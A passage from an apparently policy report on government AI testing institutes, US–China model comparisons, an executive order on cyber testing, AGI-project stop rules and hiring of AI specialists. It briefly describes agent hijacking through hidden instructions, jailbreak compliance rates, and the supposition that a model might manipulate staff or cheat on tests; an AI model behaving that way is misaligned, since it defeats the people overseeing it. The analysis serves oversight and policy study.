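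Staff at today's testing institutes would therefore be best suited to domestic regulation and an allied partnership. Under an inspection agency, they could help develop the tests. Under a non-proliferation treaty, they would mainly advise on which models were dangerous enough to control.

### Secrets, and states without experts

Sharing test methods and warnings can reveal sensitive information. A question set that measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly a guide to the hardest steps. A warning about a rival's AI system may reveal how an intelligence service learned about the system. Sharing tests more widely also makes it easier for developers to train their models on them, after which the scores are a poor measure of what the models can do.

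The network's third exercise avoided most of these problems because its members used mostly public tests and withheld the models' names. This approach works well for research on methods but poorly for the dangers that worry ministers most, because governments are least willing to share their tests for those dangers.

Two institutes could go further by running their own secret tests on the same dozen models and comparing the rankings. If the rankings matched closely, each would have some reason to trust the other's test without having seen it. Allies that already exchange intelligence could probably do this now. The US and China could more realistically share a description of what a system did and which computers it attacked, without revealing how they found out. The recipient would have less reason to believe such a warning, but could at least check the computers listed.

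States without experts complain instead that cooperation requires them to trust the states that have experts. The third exercise partly supports this, since Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests and only three members ran the cyber tests. But smaller teams contributed things the larger ones lacked. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and helped analyse the cyber results. The AI markers disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a large foreign institute that relied on automated marking would be least reliable in those languages.

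Small states can also rely on experts who work for an international body. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Council members without large intelligence services could weigh that finding against American and British claims. The finding did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, which began less than two weeks later.

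## In a race, does government expertise add safety or feed the competition?

Governments that compete over AI want much of the same information as governments that cooperate, but they have more uses for it. A minister can use a test to learn how dangerous a model would be in criminal hands, and a general can use the same test to learn how useful it would be to the armed forces. The earlier example with three futures used *h* for the harm that expertise does in a race, and the case for hiring experts weakened as *h* grew. Nobody has measured *h*, but we now have enough of a record to see how far the British and American testing bodies have moved toward national competition, and whether anyone has shown that their work helped build weapons.

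### Knowing how far ahead you are

A state that believes its rival is close behind will take more risks than one that knows it has time. In April 2026 the US center, then called CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a more modest estimate than its chosen benchmarks, placing the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger.

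Suppose American officials are considering a three-month delay for safety work while Chinese developers carry on at the same pace. The delay would leave the US a month behind if its lead is two months, but still five months ahead if its lead is eight. An accurate measurement of the lead can therefore show officials that they can delay without falling behind, if leaders are willing to give up some of the lead for safety.

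CAISI's estimate compares publicly released models, so a Chinese company with a better unreleased model would be closer than the estimate suggests. Accurate measurement can also alarm people. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had first completed it only three months earlier. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, but Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.

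Experts can also set safety terms for what the government buys. NIST (2026) lists the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, among the center's partners. A department that wants an AI agent to handle its email could require the seller to show that the agent resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message the agent will read. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models.

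A government can set purchasing terms without new legislation, but they bind only companies that want the contract and cover only the product sold, not models a company uses internally. A government in a hurry could also use its buying power to ask for fewer restrictions.

### Stop rules for a state-run project

If a government took over frontier development itself, its experts could have much more influence over the work than they have over private companies. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out rules for a project in which the US government builds AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She takes no position on whether the government should build it.

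In her plan, any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run by going to one designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The staff might have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams, and a few more hours before a credible threat went to the project's board. The president could also order a halt.

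The plan also schedules stops before training, after the main phase of training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and each time the model gains access to more systems or data. At each stop, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved, so the project would stop by default if the board was in doubt.

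Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts as full members of this board, with legal authority from Congress, and names the US center as one obvious place to recruit them. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, four physicists advised the committee on atomic policy but were not members, and their recommendations were not binding. The need for such experts is a strong reason to build expertise before a race intensifies, because a crash project would hire every AI researcher it could find, leaving few independent ones to judge its work.

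The plan is weakest under pressure from the race itself. A single national project would remove the competition between American companies that makes them reluctant to stop, but competition with China would remain. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of being overtaken could tempt the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. She would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she concedes that the two can't be clearly separated. She also doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a board that applied the rule strictly would keep stopping the project. A president who thought China was about to catch up would then have a motive to replace the board or persuade Congress to change the rule.

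### How a safety test becomes useful to the military

The same evaluation can serve both safety and competition. A model that can take over a simulated company network is dangerous in the hands of criminals and useful to an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions are realistic and ambiguous, so that the same process could produce a useful material or a harmful one. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. A model that scores higher would be more help to both a novice poisoner and a legitimate chemist, so a company could treat the test as a warning or as a target.

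Testers also have jailbreaks and unguarded models that a military would want. The center's agreements with developers waive the usual terms of service so that its staff can jailbreak models, and its testers work with versions whose safeguards are off. An intelligence agency could use either with little modification, but it probably doesn't need the testers to get them. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer of that size can ask a company directly for a version with fewer restrictions, so the testers contribute less to military use than their access suggests.

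Dependence on security agencies could matter more in the long run. They have money, secure buildings, cleared staff and a continuing demand for results, while the center has a small budget and needs their secrets for some of its tests. The center chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members include the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects American systems. One of the taskforce's goals, according to NIST, is to give findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". Some of those agencies have purely defensive missions, but the missions of the NSA and the Pentagon also include attack.

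### Five signs that a testing body has changed purpose

A testing body's mandate, its host department, who receives its results, what it publishes and whose models it tests are better evidence of its purpose than its name. A body that moved from a science ministry to a defence ministry, stopped publishing and tested only foreign models would have changed purpose even if it kept its name. The table applies these indicators to UK AISI, the US center and the classified tests that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

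| | UK AISI since February 2025 | US center in 2026 | Tests under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Serious risks with security implications, including crime | Secure American AI, promote its adoption, track competition with China | Assess advanced cyber capabilities |
| Host | Science and technology department | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA |
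| Who receives results | Ministers, developers, cyber defence officials | Developers and national security agencies | The agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| What it publishes | Evaluations, research and an account of its own accident | Detailed reports on Chinese models, among other research | Nothing required; the process is classified |
| Whose models | Mainly those of American companies | American and Chinese companies' | Those of developers who volunteer |

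Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the "Safety" in UK AISI's name would become "Security". He gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. He also said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias, and that its work would not change.

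He was right about much of it. The institute had tested models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before its name included "Security". The announcement narrowed the institute's remit on social harms and widened it on crime. The partnership with a defence laboratory was a real step toward the military, but the institute stayed in the science department, continued to publish and still gave developers its findings. Of the five indicators, the mandate changed somewhat and the other four hardly changed.

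UK AISI also kept working on the risk that AI systems might escape human control, which has little to do with beating another country. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI and others. This is good evidence that the institute remained interested in safety after its name changed. The work may still have competitive value, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product and would be a better weapon.

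The American center has moved further. In March 2026 NIST gave it five areas of focus: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking strategic competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting that AI from adversaries. The first three are about prosperity or rivalry, and the last two are about the security of American systems. The list does not include reducing AI's risks to the public as a separate aim, although the center's tests of dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities serve that aim in practice.

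Some of the center's measurements would make little sense as safety research. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, the center recorded that people had downloaded the model only a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open-weight model. NIST also reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Download counts mainly interest a government that wants the world to use its own country's AI, though they have some bearing on safety because a flawed model does no harm if nobody uses it.

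### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It begins with American "global AI dominance", but most of its instructions are about defending computers.

CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, must issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury must consult the NSA and others, then set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to find and confirm software flaws, then coordinate patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

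A list of unpatched flaws is useful to attackers. The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for intelligence and military use. The order doesn't specify how the clearinghouse should relate to that procedure, so it is unclear whether every flaw the clearinghouse confirms will be reported to the people who can fix it.

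Section 3, on testing, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer who joins can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access and that some in the industry wanted 14.

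NIST, including the center, has only a consulting role in this. According to BGR, the signed order added Commerce to the draft's list of departments to consult. But the director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting other officials, and the order names none from Commerce. The body with the most experience working with developers on these tests therefore has less formal influence than the Treasury.

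The sentence on the NSA director's role refers to "such a determination", which could mean the threshold, the status of each model or both. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both. She objects that the same official would set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so using them would help limit industry influence. It would do less to limit military influence, because the Pentagon already has contracts with the centres she names.

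The order's tests score very differently from UK AISI's on the five indicators. An intelligence agency has the decisive vote, the benchmarks are secret and the public has no right to see any result. But the tests measure hacking ability, and a government has the same legitimate reasons to keep them secret as it has with tests for biological weapons. The order does not direct any agency to build a cyberweapon. It requires suitable limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves those limits to be set in the framework, so it is unclear from the text alone whether the NSA may use a developer's model for anything except testing.

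### How the center measures Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public work compares Chinese AI models with American ones. It published the first comparison in September 2025, following instructions in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. That comparison tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July.

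| Chinese model | Capability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models answered 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | No results reported |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind overall and 4 in cyber | Resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks; never refused to develop a software exploit |
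| Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones"; leading American models reached 28.5 | Did not refuse to develop exploits |

To estimate the lag in months, the center uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center finds the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for when American models had reached the same ability.

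On the published ability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The lag varies by subject and seems to be changing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read the center's spring results as showing a growing gap. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February in cyber. Its lag was smaller than DeepSeek's, at least when measured in months.

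Kimi K3's result also depends on the test. Its average of 17 steps in "The Last Ones" is close to the 16 that UK AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from five months earlier. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers could run only a few cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they called their results preliminary.

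### Are the comparisons fair?

The result depends heavily on which tests are chosen. DeepSeek's model was about as good as Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks in the V4 report, and the whole gap comes from the other three.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the six software, science and mathematics tests below the gap | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 46% | 32% |
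| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% |

A sceptic could say that the center found a large lag because it included three tests that suit American models. It built two of them itself and keeps PortBench private, so outsiders can't rerun it. Cyber counts for a fifth of the total, but the only cyber score in the table, DeepSeek's 32%, is an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

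The center has a reasonable answer. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are also not public, and a model that does well on public tests but worse on private ones may have already seen some of the public questions. Several of the other six tests are now so easy that every strong model scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap.

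Safeguards are harder to compare fairly. The center downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the protections the public gets, including separate filters. The center acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards. The comparison is still a fair guide to the risk from a downloaded model, since anyone who downloads it can run it without filters, but it is a poorer guide to whether Chinese companies take less care than American ones.

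The September 2025 report's finding on propaganda is the most open to criticism. The report found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The AI Action Plan had called for a test of Chinese government talking points. A neutral evaluator would also have tested whether American models repeat misleading claims that suit Washington, but the published findings contain no such comparison. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

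Later reports read less like advertising. The V4 report found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 report called that model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. To treat Z.ai fairly, the testers used its recommended prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. British participation in the Kimi K3 assessment gives some further assurance, because Britain has less to gain than the United States from an American victory.

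Publishing accurate test results is usually good science, but it can also feed the race. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the model's weak cyber scores to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The scores are consistent with the accusation, since a model trained mainly on answers about general knowledge and programming might learn little about hacking, but they don't prove it. Senator Ted Budd also valued the comparisons for competitive reasons. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, prompted by reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing, Budd (2026) praised it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

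### Has safety testing sped up weapons work?

No public evidence shows that testing by UK AISI or the US center has sped up the development of a weapon. The record does show that their purpose has changed, slightly in Britain and substantially in the US, and that test results have a route to agencies that could use them for attack. Proving that testing had sped up development would take evidence that somebody used that route, such as a procurement document citing a test score as the reason for choosing a model for an offensive system, or a former official's testimony that an agency had used a tester's jailbreak in an operation.

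The lack of such proof is only mildly reassuring, because governments would classify almost all of it. It is also hard to know how much difference the testers would have made. A military that can buy the models, hire the companies' engineers and run its own experiments would learn most of what a testing institute knows, perhaps a few months later. The most likely harm is therefore that testers save a military a modest amount of time, plus any effect published comparisons have in making each side feel that it is in a race. This suggests that *h* is small for the British institute, but it is much more uncertain for the new American arrangements, because the tests that matter most are secret.

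Defenders of a security role argue that it protects safety work, because ministers rarely cut national security first, and that an institute with cleared staff can learn what hostile states and criminals are trying to do with AI. Tests for nuclear misuse support the second argument because they depend on secret knowledge. The evidence on funding is mixed. UK AISI received a large increase after it put "Security" in its name, but the American center, whose mandate is more openly about national rivalry, has about an eighth of UK AISI's regular budget.

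The history of the US Atomic Energy Commission helps show when mixed purposes do damage. The commission built the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics had good reason to think that it was putting promotion ahead of safety. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, experts from its own laboratories questioned safety standards that it had defended. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US center now has a similar mix of tasks, since it must encourage the use of American AI and report on its dangers. The conflict is milder because the center doesn't license anything, but a minister who reads its advice should still know about it.

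The Vela programme turned out better. From about 1960 the Pentagon's research agency paid seismologists to work out how to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. The money helped set up a network of about 120 standardised recording stations around the world, whose data civilian scientists could use freely. The programme served American intelligence on Soviet tests, but it also helped make limits on testing easier to check, including the 1974 treaty that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons.

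The military funded Vela, but its purpose was to detect nuclear tests that a treaty might forbid, and outsiders could examine much of the data. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar project at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories to develop ways of verifying limits on AI. The project would be kept outside the most secret part of a national AGI programme so that foreign scientists could take part. Executive Order 14409 does not assign this kind of verification work to the Treasury, the NSA or CISA.

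## How can governments hire and keep AI specialists?

Governments recruit AI specialists from the same small pool as the companies that build the models, and they can't match what those companies pay. UK AISI has still hired more than 100 technical staff. There is little public evidence about how long such people stay, so it is harder to tell whether a government can keep them.

### What the jobs pay

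The best-paid technical jobs at the British and American testing bodies pay almost the same. The British range below comes from the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 advertisement that lists pay at five levels. The American range comes from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Policy Officer* (2026), which advertises a job unrelated to AI but at the same grade as the AI Office's technology specialists. Conversions use $1.34 to the pound, as before, and an assumed $1.15 to the euro.

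| Job | Advertised annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, levels 3 to 7 | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$194,000 |
| US center, frontier assessment team | $121,785–$197,200 | $122,000–$197,000 |
| European Commission, AI Office specialists' grade | €53,400–€60,400 | $61,000–$69,000 |

The EU jobs are better paid than they look, because Commission staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax and can receive allowances for moving abroad and for children. For similar AI Office jobs advertised in 2024, someone with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels would take home about €4,670 a month, or €6,170 with two small children, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. The lower figure is about $64,000 a year, so an experienced specialist in Brussels takes home roughly as much as a UK AISI recruit at the bottom of the technical scale, who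 earns £65,000 before income tax and national insurance.

Companies pay much more. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers in San Francisco commonly reached $300,000 or more before equity, which is shares granted on top of salary. Employees usually gain full ownership of these shares, or "vest", over about four years. For example, someone with a $300,000 salary and a $1.2 million share grant would earn $600,000 a year, about three times the top salary at either testing body. If the shares doubled in value before they vested, that person would earn $900,000 a year.

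A government could afford to narrow this gap for a small team, though getting permission to pay higher salaries is usually harder than finding the money. Doubling the pay of 100 people who each earn £145,000 would cost £14.5 million a year, about a quarter of the £60 million a year planned for UK AISI before its latest funding increase.

### Which obstacles can money remove?

Federal law caps most American civil service salaries, and the US center's advertised maximum of $197,200 is the cap for 2026. A larger budget would let the center hire more people, but it couldn't pay any of them above the cap without a special exemption. UK AISI pays more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a technical allowance, which makes up almost half the salary at the top level. But the top salary was £145,000 in October 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*,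 and it was the same in August 2026, because the base salary had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. Recruits gained only a slightly larger pension, since the employer's contribution depends on the base.

Hiring is also slow. The people UK AISI wants are used to starting work within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by 8 September 2026 for about 40 posts to be filled during 2027. Some of the posts are legal and administrative, and the first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six years in total. Applicants join a database and must pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission can hire them. More recruiters might speed this up a little, but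 most of the delay comes from the procedure itself.

The US center hires under an authority for occupations with severe shortages, so it doesn't have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. But other requirements fit the work poorly. NIST asks candidates for the center's frontier assessment team to show experience in "customer service", and reads only the first two pages of a résumé. New staff may also have to serve a trial year, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. A higher salary would only partly make up for that risk.

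Security clearance requirements can exclude people whatever the salary. NIST requires applicants for one of the center's cyber jobs to already hold a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence (TS/SCI), which few researchers at AI companies are likely to have. More money for vetting would shorten the queue for new clearances, but it wouldn't help applicants for jobs that require one already. UK AISI instead sponsors recruits through vetting, and some of its jobs don't require vetting. According to its *Careers* page, the usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level requires at least ten.

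Nationality rules further limit whom governments can hire, and only changing the rules would remove that limit. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. The US center's advertisement for a research scientist, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, requires American citizenship. The AI Office requires EU citizenship and a working knowledge of two EU languages. An Indian researcher in San Francisco could therefore join UK AISI but not the other two, and a British researcher at Google DeepMind in London couldn't join the AI Office without also holding EU citizenship.

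Conflict-of-interest rules are most awkward for people who own company shares. The center's staff must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, and federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. A recruit can sell vested shares but usually forfeits the rest on leaving the company. In the example above, someone who left after two years would give up $600,000. A government could make up the loss, but ministers would struggle to defend the payment. According to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, the US government allows managers on unpaid leave from technology companies to keep unvested stock while they serve, with the approval of the Justice Department's legal office. This spares them the loss of their shares but leaves them with a financial stake in the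 company.

Money is most useful for computing power, which a government can simply buy. It can't buy access to unreleased models in the same way.

### How UK AISI recruited more than 100 people

In its first 11 weeks, the British institute recruited well-known experts, among them professors from Oxford and Cambridge and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who joined its advisory board. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 by May, when it announced an office in San Francisco to help it hire more (AI Security Institute progress reports).

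British civil service jobs normally require open competition. In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, for a faster method. The two bodies developed "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint people to specified types of role without a full open competition. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored the results. The pilot began with a few appointments, and the Commission expanded it as the institute's reporting improved. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. Neither body gives the number of people hired this way, and the institute had recruited many of its early researchers before the pilot could have had much effect.

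The institute also uses the work itself to attract applicants, offering access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and direct contact with the prime minister's office. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement names Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as the team's adviser and mentions colleagues from Anthropic. Researchers who fear that a government job would stall their careers can see that respected people have taken one.

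UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US center, but their top salaries are similar, so pay alone can't explain the difference. The British budget is several times larger, and Britain recruits from many more nationalities. A salary of $194,000 is also probably more competitive in London than $197,000 is in San Francisco, where the US center has posts. These factors all applied at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

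### How long do specialists stay?

None of the three offices appears to publish staff turnover figures. The best sign that UK AISI is worried about turnover is its 2026 advertisement for someone to work on pay and retention, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, which calls both top priorities for the director and chief technical officer.

Some senior researchers have already left their posts. The AI Security Institute's *About* page listed Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the careers page listed him as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The careers page gives no reasons, and two changes don't establish a trend. But an institute that uses senior researchers' names to attract staff may find hiring harder when those researchers leave.

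There is little evidence about where AI specialists go when they leave government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Others will probably make similar moves, because experience in government testing is useful to a company that needs to pass the tests, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many will.

Hiring speed and retention have to be considered together because both affect how many posts are empty. If people stay an average of *T* years and a post takes *v* years to refill, the share of posts that are empty at any time is *v* ÷ (*T* + *v*).

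| Average stay | Empty posts if refilling takes six months | Empty posts if refilling takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 4% |
| 4 years | 11% | 2% |
| 6 years | 8% | 1% |

An office that fills posts within a month can have fewer vacancies than one that hires slowly, even if its staff leave after two years and the slower office's staff stay for six. Its staff will have less experience, though. If everyone stays for exactly two years and people join at a steady rate, the average employee has been there for one year.

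### Other routes into government

The US has tried several ways to bring in technical people without offering them a normal civil service career. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began a government-wide "AI talent surge", and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. Many were hired to help agencies use AI rather than to test frontier models. It is unclear how many remained after the 2025 dismissals.

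The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists for two-year terms. In April 2026 the federal personnel office had more than 700 vetted candidates for agencies to choose from, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. By May agencies had hired about 200, but only about 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 in November, half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding, and another official said veterans' preference had made hiring difficult.

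These numbers show that a government can attract applicants much faster than it can get them started in the job. They are not evidence that it can build a testing institute this way, because most recruits are software engineers and data scientists who will modernise ordinary government systems. The 500 also replace only about 3% of the more than 16,500 IT staff the federal government had lost under Trump by May. Their terms begin to end in 2028, and nobody will know before then how many will stay.

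Fellowships have the same limitation. Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, reports on one federal scheme's graduation in July. The record class is good evidence that the scheme can recruit, but we would need to know how many graduates are still in government a few years later to judge whether it builds lasting expertise.

Secondments can bring in more experienced people. In May, the Tech Force had at least 15 company managers in its pipeline, and the first was about to start. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, will nominate employees for temporary service and later help Tech Force alumni find private-sector jobs. That help makes government service less of a career risk, but recruits may work alongside employees of companies that could later hire them.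 The next section covers how such ties affect judgment.

Academic appointments involve no company shares and less civil service procedure. Under NIST's PREP programme, a university employs a researcher to work on a NIST project. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised such a post for AI evaluation in April. The arrangement is useful for research on test methods, but less suitable for handling secret material or briefing a minister at short notice, because the researcher works for the university.

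### How many specialists are enough?

A government that only wants to read other people's evidence needs few specialists, and the number depends more on the range of subjects than on the amount of reading. It might want expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, safeguards, model behaviour, statistics and computing. One person could cover each subject, but if each of the six has a one-in-four chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least two is about 47%. Adding a second person for each subject would bring the team to 12.

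Running independent tests takes many more people. Suppose a government tests 12 models a year, which is roughly UK AISI's rate so far, and testing each model takes a team of five in each of four areas for four weeks. That is 12 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 960 person-weeks, or about 22 people working 44 weeks a year. But companies don't space their releases evenly. If three models arrive together, the government needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 testers at once. It also needs other staff to design new tests, run the computers and keep the agents contained.

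These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff are not excessive for a state that wants to do broad testing itself. Such a state would also need other staff. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertisement puts the whole organisation at about 200, including policy, operations and national security staff. A government that relies on an ally or a contractor for most tests could manage with perhaps a dozen people to read the results and a few to rerun the most important tests. A pause would also require chip specialists and inspectors, so the number of staff needed depends on the strategy.

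AI systems that automate research could reduce the number of testers a government needs. Suppose they can do 60% of the testing work, such as setting up runs and sorting records, ten times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls to 46% of its former level (0.4 + 0.06), so the government needs about 10 testers instead of 22. If companies use the same tools to release twice as many models, it needs about 20 again.

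The remaining work is also harder. Someone has to decide what is worth testing, work out whether an agent has cheated, and notice when an automated marker is too lenient, as those in the international testing exercise usually were. A government could hire fewer, more senior people, but companies pay most to keep them. It would also have fewer junior posts in which new testers could learn to catch such mistakes.

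## Do expert regulators come to think like the companies they oversee?

Testers who used to work for an AI company, or hope to work for one, may judge that company too kindly. Studies of other industries find this in some agencies and the opposite in others. No public evidence shows that a company has skewed the findings of UK AISI, the US center or the EU AI Office, although all three depend on companies in ways that could allow it.

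*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reserves the word "capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of the move. The British and American testers make no rules, so capture there would mean tests, findings or advice bent in the companies' favour.

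Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation. In the earlier example of the minister, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models cut the expected loss from 9 to 4.9. If industry influence lowered the catch rate to 70%, the loss would be 6.9, so the test would still be worth having. At 50% the loss would be 10.9, and a minister who kept trusting the test would do worse than one who restricted every model without testing.

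### Money, culture and information

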